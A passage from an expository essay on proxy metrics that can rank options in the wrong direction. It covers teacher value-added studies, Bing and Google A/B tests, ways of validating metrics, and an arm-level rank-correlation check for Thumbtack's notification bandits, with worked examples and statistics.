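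In the 2010 study, Carrell and West also ranked the calculus professors by each of the two estimated effects. The correlation between the ranks was −0.68, a much larger number that makes the reversal look strong. The professor who ranked last on later courses ranked seventh best on calculus. Carrell and West give no margin of error for this correlation, and their estimation method may account for much of it.

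The method uses shrinkage, which pulls a professor's estimate towards zero when there is little data behind it. The model also estimates λ₁ and λ₂ together. Section shocks move calculus and later scores together almost perfectly, so if a professor's students do well on both, the most likely reason is lucky sections. The estimates therefore depend mostly on the gap between the two scores. A professor whose students do better in calculus than afterwards gets a positive λ₁ and a negative λ₂, and the two rankings start to look like the reverse of each other.

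Based on the published variances, this distortion can be large. Suppose each professor teaches seven sections of 20 students, with six later grades per student, which is close to the averages in the academy's data. If the true effects have a correlation of −0.15, the standard formula for shrunken estimates gives estimates with a correlation of about −0.6. Even if the true effects are unrelated, the estimates have a correlation of about −0.4. The correlation of −0.68 is therefore weak evidence that the best calculus professors do the most harm later.

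Carrell and West don't report how individual students' calculus scores correlate with their later ones, but the correlation is very likely positive, since able students tend to do well in both. The section shocks are consistent with this. Their covariance across the two sets of courses is +0.0251, about 60 times the size of the covariance between professors' effects. As with the three messages, a positive relation at that level doesn't show how the arms compare.

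### Experienced professors

The best evidence for a reversal comes from comparing kinds of professor. In 2008, Carrell and West related students' grades directly to their calculus professor's rank, degree and experience, which avoids the shrunken estimates. The table gives the differences in student grades, measured in standard deviations, with standard errors in brackets.

| Calculus professor | Calculus grade | Later grades |
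| --- | --- | --- |
| Each extra year of teaching at the academy | −0.007 (0.003) | +0.007 (0.002) |
| Assistant professor instead of lecturer | −0.040 (0.034) | +0.037 (0.020) |
| Associate professor instead of lecturer | −0.017 (0.058) | +0.042 (0.044) |
| Full professor instead of lecturer | −0.140 (0.069) | +0.101 (0.050) |
| Doctorate instead of master's degree | −0.063 (0.033) | +0.007 (0.019) |

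The sign changes in every row. The rows aren't independent, because full professors also tend to have doctorates and long experience, and several of the differences could be due to chance. But the result for experience is statistically significant in both columns. An academy that hired calculus teachers based on their students' calculus grades would favour newcomers, mostly young officers with master's degrees, and its students would do slightly worse in engineering.

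Random assignment makes this a fair comparison of the professors the academy had. The comparison doesn't show that a professor's teaching changes with experience, since professors who stay for many years may have taught differently from the start.

### Student evaluations

Student evaluations are an even faster proxy than grades. In the 2010 study, Carrell and West found that professors with better evaluations tended to have higher value added in calculus (a rank correlation of 0.36) and lower value added in later courses (−0.31). Regressions on six separate evaluation questions showed the same pattern.

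These results use the shrunken estimates. If the two sets of estimates are partly mirror images, good evaluations, like anything else that goes with a high λ₁, will tend to go with a low λ₂. The 2008 analysis avoids this problem. Carrell and West compared each student's grades with the evaluations that students in the professor's other sections had given. Better evaluations went with better calculus grades on all nine questions, though only three of the results were significant. For later grades, seven of the nine relations were slightly positive and two slightly negative, and none was significant at the 5% level. So the academy's evaluations give some information about grades in the introductory course, but it is doubtful that good evaluations predict worse grades in later courses.

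### Why good early scores might do harm

Carrell and West say they can only speculate about the cause. Lenient grading is unlikely because the marking was shared. Students dropping out doesn't seem to explain the results either, because professors' characteristics didn't predict which students left.

They mainly suggest that inexperienced professors teach more closely to the exam. Every professor sees the exam in advance and decides how much time to spend on material that raises the score. More experienced professors may cover a broader range and leave students with a deeper understanding, which helps in engineering but not on the calculus exam. Teaching to the exam would then resemble a drug that improves the proxy but does harm in another way, because exam practice leaves less time for everything else. If this is the cause, a new exam that teachers can't prepare for would be a better proxy.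 Barlevy and Neal, whom they cite, proposed a pay scheme for teachers that requires entirely new questions every time.

Students' effort may also change. An easy calculus course could leave students with poor study habits or too high an opinion of their own ability, so that they work less in later courses. Or students with a disappointing calculus grade may work harder afterwards to make up for it, and a professor who taught calculus badly would then get credit for their high later grades. Follow-on grades are themselves a proxy for what students have learned, and they would be a poor one if this happened.

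### Other subjects, colleges and schools

The reversal doesn't extend to the academy's other subjects. Carrell and West estimated persistence between 0.01 and 0.08 for chemistry and physics, and between −0.05 and +0.05 for English and history, so a professor's effect on grades in those subjects almost disappeared by the next course. They suggest that humanities courses may build on each other less, and that essay grades are more subjective.

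Insler, McQuoid and colleagues (2021), in *Fear and Loathing in the Classroom*, also used randomly assigned instructors, common exams graded by a committee, and follow-on courses, but they found the opposite sign. Instructors who raised their students' scores on the common final exam also raised those students' performance in the next course. However, instructors whom students liked and considered easy were especially harmful to later performance.

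At Bocconi University in Milan, which also assigned students to teachers at random, Braga, Paccagnella and Pellizzari found that teachers whose students did better in later courses received worse evaluations. This supports the 2010 claim about evaluations at the academy, but it doesn't show whether teachers who raise exam scores in their own course lower them in later ones.

Schoolteachers' effects on test scores usually fade without changing sign. Carrell and West cite an estimate by Jacob, Lefgren and Sims that 20% of the effect persists into the following year. Although the gains seem to fade within a few years, Chetty, Friedman and Rockoff found that pupils whose teachers had raised test scores more were more likely to attend college and earned more as adults.

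Warnick, Light and Yim (2025), in *Instructor Value-Added in Post-Secondary Education*, studied ordinary colleges, where students choose their own instructors. They used data from Purdue University in Indiana and 33 public universities in Texas. For fairness, they compared students in the same course who had taken similar courses before, assuming that past choices reflect a student's plans. In organic chemistry, for example, this separates students who plan to become doctors from those who plan to become chemists.

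From 2018, Purdue randomly broke ties between students who had asked for the same courses, which made it possible to check the method. If value added is unbiased, a predicted gain of one point should correspond to an actual gain of one point on average. When the estimates controlled only for students' earlier grades, test scores and background, the actual gain per predicted point was 0.25 to 0.33 points. It was 0.71 to 0.91 points when they also controlled for course histories.

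By this method, an instructor one standard deviation above average raises students' grade average in the next semester by 0.13 points, and their earnings six years after starting college by 17%. That is a remarkably large effect for one instructor, and the Texas estimate depends on course histories capturing nearly everything that drives students' choices. Warnick and colleagues don't compare instructors' effects on grades in their own courses with their later effects, so their study can't confirm or refute the reversal in calculus.

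One study tested teaching evaluations with data from Texas Tech University. Instructors with ratings one standard deviation higher had slightly higher value added to next-semester grades (0.10 standard deviations) and no detectable difference in value added to earnings. Ratings correlated more strongly with lenient grading than with either measure of value added. Carrell and West (2010) found the opposite sign for later grades, but they used grades in follow-on courses at the Air Force Academy, which all require calculus, while the Texas Tech measure covers whatever courses a student takes next.

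These studies differ in the proxy, the later outcome, the subject and how much students can choose. Any of these differences might change the sign, so a college can't settle the sign of its own proxy by picking one study. Even within the academy, a physics department that avoided instructors whose students had high exam scores, because of the calculus results, would have had no evidence that this helped anyone.

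Texas Tech seems to act on its evaluations. Among instructors without long-term contracts, those in the bottom 5% of ratings were nearly 30% less likely to return the next year than those in the top 5%. Warnick and colleagues estimate that replacing about as many instructors, but choosing them by their effects on students' earnings, would raise those earnings by 2.7%. But those effects take up to six years to observe. Next-semester grades are available much sooner, and how much a college would gain by using them instead depends on how closely instructors' effects on grades track their effects on earnings.

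## Search queries, advertising load and the direction of a metric

Web companies run randomised trials called A/B tests. In the simplest kind, the company shows the existing product to a random half of its users (the control) and a changed version to the other half (the treatment), then compares the average of each metric. With only two arms, a metric ranks them correctly if the difference between the averages has the right sign. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes a test at Bing, Microsoft's search engine, in which two of the most important metrics had the wrong sign.

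### The Bing bug

In a Bing experiment, a bug in the treatment gave users very poor search results. Queries per user rose by more than 10% and revenue per user by more than 30%. Bing's executives had set long-term goals of increasing its share of all web searches and its revenue per search, and the bug seemed to serve both. If the increases were exactly 10% and 30%, revenue per query rose by about 18% (1.30 / 1.10 = 1.18).

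When people didn't find what they wanted, they searched again and clicked on more ads, which looked more relevant next to bad results. Kohavi and colleagues compare this to a shop that raises its prices and earns more until its customers go elsewhere.

To find a better metric, they split the number of queries Bing receives in a month into three factors:

queries per month = users per month × sessions per user × queries per session

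A session starts with a query and ends once the user has been inactive for 30 minutes. An A/B test fixes the number of users in each arm, so the treatment can change only queries per session and sessions per user. The product of these two is queries per user.

When results get worse, queries per session rises at once, because someone who still needs an answer rephrases the query. Sessions per user falls only as people start using another search engine, which takes longer. Kohavi and colleagues don't report how sessions per user changed in this test, so the numbers below are invented:

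| | Sessions per user in a month | Queries per session | Queries per user |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Control | 10 | 2 | 20 |
| Bug, at first | 9.8 | 2.25 | 22.05 (+10%) |
| Bug, after some users have left | 8 | 2.25 | 18 (−10%) |

In this example, queries per user favours the bug until sessions per user has fallen by 11%.

Kohavi and colleagues inferred rather than measured the long-term loss from this bug. Another of their tests makes the inference more plausible, because a bug in that test also gave users a very bad experience, and those users had not fully recovered three months later.

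Bing's experimenters chose sessions per user as a key part of their main criterion for judging tests, since satisfied users come back more often. Queries per session is harder to interpret, because a fall can mean that people found their answer quickly or that they gave up. The experimenters therefore recommended reducing it only if users still complete their tasks. They also advised against using revenue per user as a goal without a check on metrics such as sessions per user.

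Sessions per user is hard to measure precisely. A longer test brings in more users, which narrows the confidence interval for most metrics. The width of the interval for a percentage change is roughly proportional to the metric's standard deviation divided by its mean and by the square root of the number of users. As a test goes on, the standard deviation of sessions per user grows faster than its mean, which almost cancels the benefit of the extra users. Over 31 days, the width changed by less than 10%. A more precise estimate therefore requires more users per day.

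Clicks misled Bing's experimenters in a different way. In one test, extra code that ran whenever a user clicked on a search result slowed the page slightly, yet the number of recorded clicks went up. Some browsers, especially Safari, often cancel the message that reports a click when the user leaves the page, and the delay gave more of these messages time to arrive. The extra code made click recording more complete but the product slightly worse. Internet Explorer didn't cancel the messages, so an increase that appeared only in other browsers was a sign of this problem.

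### Google's advertising load

A single metric can also change sign over time. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes how Google measured changes in people's willingness to click on search ads. The paper calls a decline "ads blindness" and an increase "ads sightedness".

An ordinary A/B test that runs for months measures what users learn together with the immediate effect of the treatment. The immediate effect is often much larger, and it shifts with the seasons and with other changes to Google's systems. Even a small shift can hide the learned effect. Hohnhold and colleagues found it practically impossible to correct for these shifts with statistical models.

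They instead compared people who were seeing the same ads but had seen different ads in the past. The simplest way is to add a post-period after the treatment ends, when both groups see the normal ads. Any remaining difference between them comes from what they experienced during the test. A similar comparison before the test checks that the groups started out alike.

A post-period gives no answer until the treatment ends, which can take several months. To follow the learning as it happened, Google ran another experiment alongside the long one. Each day it drew a new random set of users from a large pool and gave them the treatment for that day only. These users saw the same ads as the long-term treatment group, but almost all their past experience was with the normal ads. (Google identified users by browser cookies, so it called this a cookie-day experiment.)

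Suppose a results page has two ads and people click on each one 5% of the time, which gives 10 clicks per 100 pages. The treatment adds a third, weaker ad, and people click on each ad 4% of the time, which gives 12 clicks. After several months, they are 25% less likely to click on any ad. The table shows clicks per 100 pages in each comparison.

| Comparison | Long-term treatment group | Other group | Difference |
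| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start of the test, three ads against two | 12 | 10 | +20% (immediate effect) |
| End of the test, three ads against two | 9 | 10 | −10% (both effects) |
| End of the test, three ads for both, but only for a day in the other group | 9 | 12 | −25% (learned effect) |
| Post-period, two ads for both | 7.5 | 10 | −25% (learned effect) |

The two effects multiply: 1.20 × 0.75 = 0.90.

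Hohnhold and colleagues plotted the learned effect for ten changes to the number and ranking of ads. Each time, people's willingness to click moved roughly exponentially toward a new level, at the same learning rate for all ten changes. If the learning in the example follows such a curve with a time constant of 30 days (an invented figure), three ads get more clicks per day than two until day 33. Averaged over the whole test, the gain is 14% after two weeks and stays positive until day 85. An analyst using this average would therefore choose three ads after a two-week test but two after a four-month test.

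In Google's data, people became more or less willing to click on ads depending on the quality of the ads they had already seen or clicked on. *Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold and O'Brien, 2015) measures quality by the relevance of the ad and the quality of the page it leads to. Greg Linden's blog post *Focus on the Long-term* (2022) explains the link to revenue. Showing more ads means using weaker ones, so people gradually look at and click on ads less, and return less often. Showing fewer ads earns less money in the short term but more in the long term.

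Google changed its ad auction in 2011 to account for the long-term effect of showing each ad. It also cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half over two years. Hohnhold and colleagues report that this was good for both users and the business, but their summary gives no revenue figures.

Google couldn't run a three-month study for every new idea, so it built models that predict the long-term effect from ad quality, which can be measured during a short test. Each completed study supplied only one data point, and several studies had tested similar changes. Hohnhold and colleagues warn that a model can then look more accurate than it will be on a new kind of change. They also found that changes to page design were much harder to model.

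At Bing, by contrast, Kohavi and colleagues looked for tests in which a statistically significant effect later became significant in the opposite direction as users got used to a change or lost interest in it, and found none. Significant effects more often grew in the same direction. The two accounts are compatible, because a learned effect smaller than the immediate one changes the size of the result but not its sign. Google found strong learned effects for mobile ads. Bing's tests may also have ended too early to show a reversal.

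### Directionality and sensitivity

Queries per user lacks directionality because the Bing bug moved it in the wrong direction. Sessions per user is hard to move at all, so it lacks sensitivity. In *Online Evaluation for Effective Web Service Development*, a tutorial from the Russian search company Yandex, Budylin, Drutsa and colleagues (2018) judge a metric's direction against whether the treatment made the service better or worse for users. They cite the paper on the Bing bug and Alex Deng and Xiaolin Shi's later *Data-Driven Metric Development for Online Controlled Experiments* (2016), which Zito and colleagues also cite.

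The idea is older than A/B testing on the web. Dmitriev and Wu (2016), in *Measuring Metrics*, take a similar pair of requirements from the management writers Hauser and Katz: improving a metric should bring the company closer to its long-term goals, and individual teams should be able to affect it.

A metric with both properties is hard to find. When Zito and colleagues compared 70 metrics across more than 300 experiments, the more sensitive ones tended to correlate more weakly with the long-term north star metric.

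### Testing a metric on past experiments

Directionality requires knowing which treatments were actually good for users. Dmitriev and Wu describe how Bing tested its metrics on a collection of more than 100 past experiments:

1. Choose experiments from different parts of the product. Include some with bugs known to have harmed users and some where the current metrics seem to give the wrong answer.
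2. Label each treatment as positive or negative for users. At Bing, the person who ran the experiment and a panel of experienced analysts looked at user studies, feedback and any other available data.
3. Calculate the new metric in both arms of every experiment, and note the sign of each statistically significant difference.
4. Count how often that sign agrees with the label and how often it disagrees.
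5. Examine the disagreements individually to find out what caused them.
6. Test a promising metric again on a random sample of recent experiments.

Dmitriev and Wu found it unreliable to label an experiment as positive whenever the company launched the change, though this would take much less work. Bing ran many experiments only to learn how users behave, launched technical changes that users would never notice, and held back early versions of good ideas.

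The score they usually used was

label agreement = max(agreements, disagreements) / number of experiments

The formula takes the larger count because a lower value is better for some metrics, such as page load time. If a metric's significant changes mostly disagree with the labels, analysts treat a decrease as an improvement.

Queries per user, queries per session and the click rate on ads all matched the labels better when a decrease was counted as an improvement. When Bing's results improved, people searched less and clicked on fewer ads. The bug produced the same pattern, but here it appears across a collection of experiments. This doesn't mean Bing should minimise queries, because people also stop searching when they give up.

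Sessions per user, the metric Kohavi and colleagues preferred, had the lowest agreement of all the metrics Dmitriev and Wu compared, because its sensitivity was low. Few treatments make people search more often within a few weeks, and an experiment with no significant change counts as neither an agreement nor a disagreement. Microsoft Research's *STEDII Properties of a Good Metric* (2022) adds that in a well-optimised product such metrics are hard to improve but can easily get worse. It recommends using them as guardrails, which teams monitor for harm but don't try to raise.

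A small change to a metric's definition can make its sign more reliable. Time to Click measures how long users take to click on a result. Bing compared it with Time to Long Click, which counts only clicks after which the user stays away from the search engine for at least 30 seconds. Time to Long Click agreed with the labels three times as often and disagreed no more often. Where the two metrics moved significantly in opposite directions, Time to Long Click had the right sign.

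The score ignores the smaller count, which is a weakness. Suppose metric P agrees with the labels in 40 of 100 experiments, disagrees in 20 and shows no significant change in the rest, while metric Q agrees in 30 and never disagrees. P scores 0.40 and Q scores 0.30, even though a third of P's significant results point the wrong way. Dmitriev and Wu considered subtracting the disagreements, which would put Q ahead if the two counts had equal weight. They decided against it because disagreements at Bing usually had known causes and analysts could spot them from other metrics. When a program maximises a single proxy, no analyst is checking other metrics, so Q would be the safer choice.

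### Where the labels come from

Checking a metric against labelled experiments reveals its true direction only to the extent that the labels are correct. If Bing's panel already believed that good results lead to fewer queries, it would tend to label experiments accordingly, and queries per user would then appear to have a negative direction. The user studies and feedback reduce this risk, but the panel still has to interpret them.

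Some recent work uses labels that don't come from a panel. In *Squoosh Bench* (2026), an AI system called UX-1 predicted the results of 318 past website tests. It favoured the changed page in 126 of them, and that page had won 118, lost four and tied four. However, each label is the result on the test's own primary metric. If the Bing bug had been in the collection with queries per user as its primary metric, the benchmark would have labelled the broken search engine the winner and marked UX-1 correct for choosing it.

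The same problem affects simulated users. *Data-Driven Persona-Conditioned Agents for A/B Test Simulation* (2026) argues that a simulation should above all get the sign of an effect right, because the launch decision depends mainly on it. However, if the proxy is backwards, a simulation that correctly predicts its sign still leads to the wrong decision.

Labelled collections also cover only the kinds of change a company has already tried. Suppose a click metric agrees with the labels in 40 experiments on ranking and disagrees in five on advertising. It has the right sign in 89% of the experiments, but it was wrong in every advertising experiment, so there is no reason to trust it for the next advertising change. Dmitriev and Wu give a real example of a metric that works only for some changes. Bing could count a search as successful if the user clicked on a result and stayed for more than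 30 seconds. But a new feature that answers "time in Rome" directly on the results page makes that click unnecessary, so the success rate falls although users are better off.

They acknowledge that their collection is biased towards experiments somebody found interesting, so they also use the random sample. That sample has no labels, though, so it can confirm that a metric is sensitive but not that it has the right sign.

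A proxy can also have the right sign overall but the wrong sign for some groups of users. *PROXIMA* (2026) tests a scoring method for proxies on simulated A/B tests made from two public datasets. In the advertising data, the proxy had the right sign in every test, although its correlation with the true objective was only 0.42. In the other dataset, KuaiRec, the proxy had the right overall sign in 97% of tests but often had the opposite sign within groups of users. That may be acceptable if a company launches one version for everyone, but not if it personalises.

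### Making the product worse on purpose

Experimenters can avoid arguments about labels by running a test whose outcome they already know. In a degradation experiment, they make the product worse for a small random group of users, for example by showing less relevant search results, and check whether the metric gets worse too. In 2013, Song, Shi and Fu published a study of user engagement when search results were made less relevant. Microsoft Research recommends tests with a known outcome for particularly important metrics.

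The Bing bug was an accidental degradation experiment in which queries per user ranked the broken version higher. *SAGE* (2026) reports another accident, on a job-search service. A fault increased a measure of poor matches by 40% from one week to the next, but the closest proxy based on user behaviour, the ratio of jobs dismissed to jobs applied for, hardly moved. This proxy didn't rank the broken version higher, but it was so insensitive that a team relying on it would have missed the damage. The week-to-week comparison is weaker evidence than a randomised test because other things can also change between weeks.

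A degradation experiment harms real users, and the three-month recovery at Bing suggests that the harm can outlast the test. It also tests a metric only against the kind of damage the experimenters chose. A metric that detects irrelevant search results may still reward showing too many ads. Zito and colleagues consider labelling and degradation reasonable but hard to scale, and instead compare short-term changes in a metric with later values of the north star. They can do this for every past experiment without a panel, but the north star is so noisy that chance can make a metric look right or wrong.

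## A push-notification system and the arm-level directionality check

Dmitriev and Wu used more than 100 labelled experiments to find out whether increases in Bing's metrics were good or bad. A company with only one experiment can still check a proxy's sign if the experiment had several arms and enough time has passed to observe the true objective. Lee and colleagues did this at Thumbtack, an online marketplace for hiring local professionals such as plumbers and cleaners.

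For several weeks, Thumbtack sent users one of about five versions of a push notification, chosen at random in nearly equal shares. The true objective was conversion within 30 days, and the proxy was a signal that arrived on the day of the message. Lee and colleagues keep the signal's business meaning confidential, but users with higher values of the signal converted more often.

Across messages, however, the rank correlation between proxy and conversion was about −0.8. With five arms and no ties, a correlation of exactly −0.8 means the message the proxy ranks highest is the worst or second worst for conversion. Optimising the proxy would have steered the bandit towards messages that converted badly.

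When Lee and colleagues measured the signal over a longer window, the sign flipped. They don't explain why, but messages may differ in how quickly people respond. Suppose a discount that ends tonight brings 8% of users to the app the same day and another 1% over the following week. A reminder to book a gutter cleaning before winter brings 5% the same day and another 7% over the following week. The discount gets more same-day visits, but the reminder gets more visits in total (12% against 9%). If the reminder also leads to more bookings, only the weekly count ranks the two messages correctly.

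### The check as a procedure

Lee and colleagues make this check the first step of a longer protocol, which also covers confidence intervals and how fast a bandit learns. In practice it goes like this:

1. Take a randomised log and drop users whose 30 days aren't over yet. Otherwise late converters count as non-converters, and a message that the company introduced late looks worse than it is.
2. Average the proxy and the true objective for each arm. If some users were more likely than others to get an arm, weight each user by one divided by the probability of the arm they got.
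3. Rank the arms on both averages and correlate the ranks.
4. Bootstrap the correlation to see how much it depends on which users happened to be in the log. The natural way is to draw a new sample of users from each arm, with replacement, recalculate the correlation, and repeat this at least a thousand times.
5. If the correlation is clearly negative, stop. Otherwise, note any doubt and test the proxy live.
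6. Repeat the check from time to time, because the relation between proxy and objective can drift.

Here is an example with invented figures:

| Message | Same-day proxy | 30-day conversion | Proxy rank | Conversion rank | Squared difference in rank |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 7% | 1.0% | 4 | 1 | 9 |
| B | 8% | 1.1% | 5 | 2 | 9 |
| C | 5% | 1.2% | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| D | 6% | 1.3% | 3 | 4 | 1 |
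| E | 4% | 1.4% | 1 | 5 | 16 |

The squared differences add up to 36. For five arms without ties, Spearman's correlation is therefore 1 − 36/20 = −0.8.

Lee and colleagues deliberately set no numerical threshold for "clearly negative", because a handful of arms can't support a precise one. A positive correlation only qualifies the proxy for a live test. Thumbtack's correlation of −0.8 had a wide bootstrap interval, so it was arguably not clear enough for their stopping rule. They still recommended removing the same-day proxy, while monitoring conversions and keeping the old policy as a fallback. That seems sensible, since a longer window only adds some delay and its correlation had a better sign.

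### Why the covariance across arms matters

Lee and colleagues don't derive the check, but a short calculation shows why it works. Let p(a) be the share of users who get message a under the current policy, r(a) and Y(a) the message's average proxy and average true objective, and r̄ the average proxy over all users. Now shift the policy slightly towards messages with a high proxy:

new share of a = p(a) × [ 1 + ε × (r(a) − r̄) ]

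Here ε is a small positive number that sets the size of the shift. The new shares still add up to 1, because the distances from the average cancel out. Multiplying the change in each share by Y(a) and adding up over the messages gives

change in true objective = ε × Cov( r(a), Y(a) )

change in proxy = ε × Var( r(a) )

The proxy's variance across arms is never negative, so the proxy rises whenever the messages differ on it. The true objective rises if its covariance with the proxy across arms is positive and falls if that covariance is negative. The correlation across users doesn't appear in either formula.

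In the example, with equal shares and everything in percentage points, the covariance is −0.16 and the variance is 2. With ε = 0.25, the shares of A to E become 25%, 30%, 15%, 20% and 10%. The average proxy rises from 6% to 6.5%, and conversion falls from 1.20% to 1.16%, so conversion falls by 0.08 points for each point the proxy gains.

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) derives the general rule, which biologists know as the Price equation. If a quantity has a fixed value for each option, changing a policy's probabilities changes the quantity's average by its covariance with the ratio of new to old probabilities. If those values change too, the equation has a second term. In a messaging system, this term would matter if users grew tired of a message they got more often, as Google's users grew less willing to click on ads.

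The formula also covers some large shifts. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) analyses the common method of training a program to copy the choices made in past cases that succeeded. If "success" means a yes-or-no proxy such as a click, each message's new share is its old share times r(a) / r̄, which is the shift above with ε = 1 / r̄. In the example, copying the successes lowers conversion by 0.16 / 6, or about 0.027 points.

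A program that personalises can make a different shift for each kind of user. Writing x for what the program knows about the user, the covariance across messages is then taken separately for each x and averaged over users:

change in true objective = ε × E[ Cov( r(x, a), Y(x, a) | x ) ]

Russo proves a matching result for each situation a program can face. He divides the true gain from copying proxy successes by the gain from copying true successes. This ratio equals the correlation of the two measures across actions, multiplied by how much more strongly the choice of action affects the proxy than the true objective, in relative terms. A proxy that responds strongly to the choice of message therefore speeds up improvement when the correlation is positive and damage when it is negative.

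Even a proxy calculated from the true objective can have the wrong sign. In Russo's example, 99 arms average 0.5 but swing between very low and very high results, while one arm reliably scores around 0.9. The proxy records whether a result exceeds a threshold. At a threshold of 0.8, the reliable arm passes 92% of the time and a typical volatile arm about 30%. At 0.99, the reliable arm passes only 1.5% of the time and the volatile arm about 6%. Copying the cases that pass therefore helps at moderate thresholds but hurts at very high ones. A company that trained on its very largest orders could have the same problem.

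### Two tests with known answers

Lee and colleagues first tested the check on their simulated backwards proxy, which had a correlation of +0.77 across users but an arm-level correlation, across messages, of −1.0 (bootstrap interval −1.0 to −1.0). The policy that maximised this proxy sent everyone the worst message, so conversion was 50% below random sending and 67% below sending the best message. With the matched proxy, the policy found the best message.

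Lee and colleagues repeated the simulation with 3 to 20 arms. The arm-level correlation of the backwards proxy stayed between −1.0 and −0.84, and the policy always ended up 50% below random. This confirms that the check works in easy conditions. The arms were far apart, each simulation had at least 40,000 users, and they had built the reversal into the proxy.

The second test uses public data on forests. A classifier uses map data such as elevation to predict which of seven forest types covers a patch of land. Each type is an arm, the true objective is a correct guess, and the proxy is the classifier's confidence in that type. Lee and colleagues then gave rare types more weight in training, a common remedy when some categories have few examples. They weighted each patch by (1 / its type's share of the data) raised to the power γ.

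| γ | Arm-level correlation | Accuracy of the policy that maximises the proxy, compared with always guessing the most common type |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | +1.0 | 50% higher |
| 1 | +0.64 | between the values above and below |
| 2 | +0.21 | 27% lower |
| 3 | −0.14 | between the values above and below |
| 4 | −0.82 | 83% lower |

The unit-level correlation was positive at both γ = 2 (+0.32) and γ = 3 (+0.05), so it did not reveal the problem. Lee and colleagues conclude that only the arm-level check does. But the arm-level correlation was also positive at γ = 2, when the policy was already 27% less accurate than a single fixed guess.

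The covariance argument explains this because it describes a shift away from the policy that produced the log, which here is random guessing. The most common type covers about 49% of the patches in the full dataset, so the policy optimised for the proxy was right roughly 36% of the time at γ = 2 and 8% at γ = 4, compared with 14% for guessing at random among seven types. The proxy still improved on random guessing at γ = 2, as the positive correlation suggests, but did worse at γ = 4. The check can therefore pass a proxy that beats random assignment but does worse than always choosing the best single arm.

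The reweighting that Lee and colleagues call routine is routine only in its mildest version. The rarest type is about 100 times rarer than the most common one. At γ = 1, the usual correction, each patch of the rarest type counts about 100 times as much as one of the most common type, and the arm-level correlation is still +0.64. The correlation turns negative only at γ = 3, where each patch of the rarest type counts about a million times as much.

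### The live test that followed

After Lee and colleagues froze this analysis, Thumbtack trained a new bandit on the proxy that the protocol had selected. The new test had five messages, and a random 10% of traffic still got messages chosen by chance. In that traffic, a one-day proxy would have promoted messages that ranked in the middle or at the bottom over 25 days, which agrees with the earlier finding.

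However, the test showed no effect on the main business metric. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the messages. In the group of users that produced most of the conversions, the best and worst messages differed no more than five equally good messages would by chance. If the messages were equally good, no proxy could produce a lift by choosing among them.

The same explanation weakens the support for the check. If the messages were nearly tied over 25 days, their order was mostly noise, so the one-day proxy's disagreement with it matters little. Lee and colleagues acknowledge this and don't treat the result as a measurement of how wrong the one-day proxy was.

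In the one group where the messages clearly differed, the bandit did 43% better than random assignment (z = 3.11). Lee and colleagues don't specify whether this lift is in the proxy or in conversions, and they label the result exploratory because they found it by looking at subgroups. A z this large would occur by chance about once in 500 tests, so searching a few dozen subgroups would not easily explain it. But the bandit was compared with random assignment, so the result doesn't show that the new proxy beats the old one.

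To show that, Thumbtack would have to randomly assign users to a bandit trained on either the same-day proxy or its replacement, and compare 30-day conversions. Lee and colleagues say they did not run this experiment and call it the natural next step. It would need messages that really differ. Their evidence from practice also comes from a single company, and they publish only relative figures, so outsiders can't recalculate the intervals.

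### How much five arms can show

How surprising is a correlation of −0.8 with five arms? Five messages can come in 120 orders. If the order by proxy had nothing to do with the order by conversion, all 120 would be equally likely. One of them gives a correlation of −1, four give −0.9 and three give −0.8. So a correlation of −0.8 or lower would occur by chance in 8 of 120 cases, a one-sided p-value of 0.067. This calculation, which isn't in Lee and colleagues' paper, agrees with their description of the result as a directional flag rather than a powered test. The same method shows what other numbers of arms can reveal:

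| Number of arms | Chance of a complete reversal if the orders are unrelated | Correlation needed for a one-sided p-value below 0.05 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 17% | impossible |
| 4 | 4.2% | −1 |
| 5 | 0.8% | −0.9 or lower |
| 7 | 0.02% | about −0.71 or lower |
| 10 | less than 0.0001% | about −0.56 or lower |

Trying many proxies makes a lucky result more likely. With five arms, an unrelated proxy has a correlation of +0.8 or higher in 1 of 15 cases. A team that tries ten independent, unrelated proxies has a 50% chance of finding at least one that correlates this strongly. The risk is smaller for different windows of the same signal because they overlap, but a window that flips the sign still needs a test on new data.

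The bootstrap instead tests whether the same messages would rank in the same order with different users. In the forest test at γ = 3, the bootstrap interval excluded zero even though the correlation was only −0.14. This happened because there was enough data to determine the order of the seven arms. But nearly 40% of all possible orders of seven arms have a correlation of −0.14 or lower, so the result is weak evidence about how the proxy would rank other arms.

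The ordinary bootstrap can also be overconfident when arms are nearly tied, as Hall and Miller proved in *Using the bootstrap to quantify the authority of an empirical ranking* (2009). Suppose two messages are equally good and one is ahead in the log by 1.64 standard errors. The bootstrap resamples centre on this gap, so the same message leads in 95% of them. But two equal messages will show a gap at least this large 10% of the time, however many users the company adds. With more than two tied options, bootstrap intervals for ranks cover the true rank less often than they should, according to *Finite- and Large-Sample Inference for Ranks using Multinomial Data* (2024).

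Hall and Miller's remedy is to draw resamples much smaller than the original data, but the analyst then has to choose their size. *Finite-Sample Valid Rank Confidence Sets* (Chandra and Xie, 2025) reviews other methods and proposes one that is valid for samples of any size, even if the options are very close. For five messages, it may be simplest to calculate confidence intervals for all ten pairwise differences, widened to allow for ten comparisons. The analyst can then see which pairs differ clearly enough to rank, and whether the proxy ranks those pairs the same way.

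Shared error is a problem here too, because a message that happens to reach unusually keen users does well on both measures, like a lucky class section at the Air Force Academy. This error adds a term to the covariance of the arm averages that is, on average, roughly the within-arm covariance divided by the number of users per arm. In the five-message example, if proxy and conversion have a correlation of 0.3 within each arm, the true reversal outweighs the shared error once each message has about 400 users. If the differences between messages were ten times smaller on both measures, each message would need about 39,000 users.

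When the proxy and the true objective are positively correlated within arms, this error can't explain Thumbtack's negative result. Analysts can remove it by randomly splitting each arm's users in half, then averaging the proxy over one half and the true objective over the other. Analysts with large archives of experiments need similar corrections.

### When the favourite arm and the correlation disagree

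With ten arms, chance is less of a problem, but the correlation can be a poor guide to the arm that the proxy selects. In two constructed examples, not taken from Lee and colleagues, the arms are messages that convert 1% to 10% of users. The earlier proxy, which ranks nine of the ten correctly but scores the worst highest, has a rank correlation of +0.45, so it would pass the check and go to a live test, even though maximising it selects the worst message. A proxy that scores the best message highest but reverses the order of the other nine has a correlation of −0.45, yet maximising it selects the best message.

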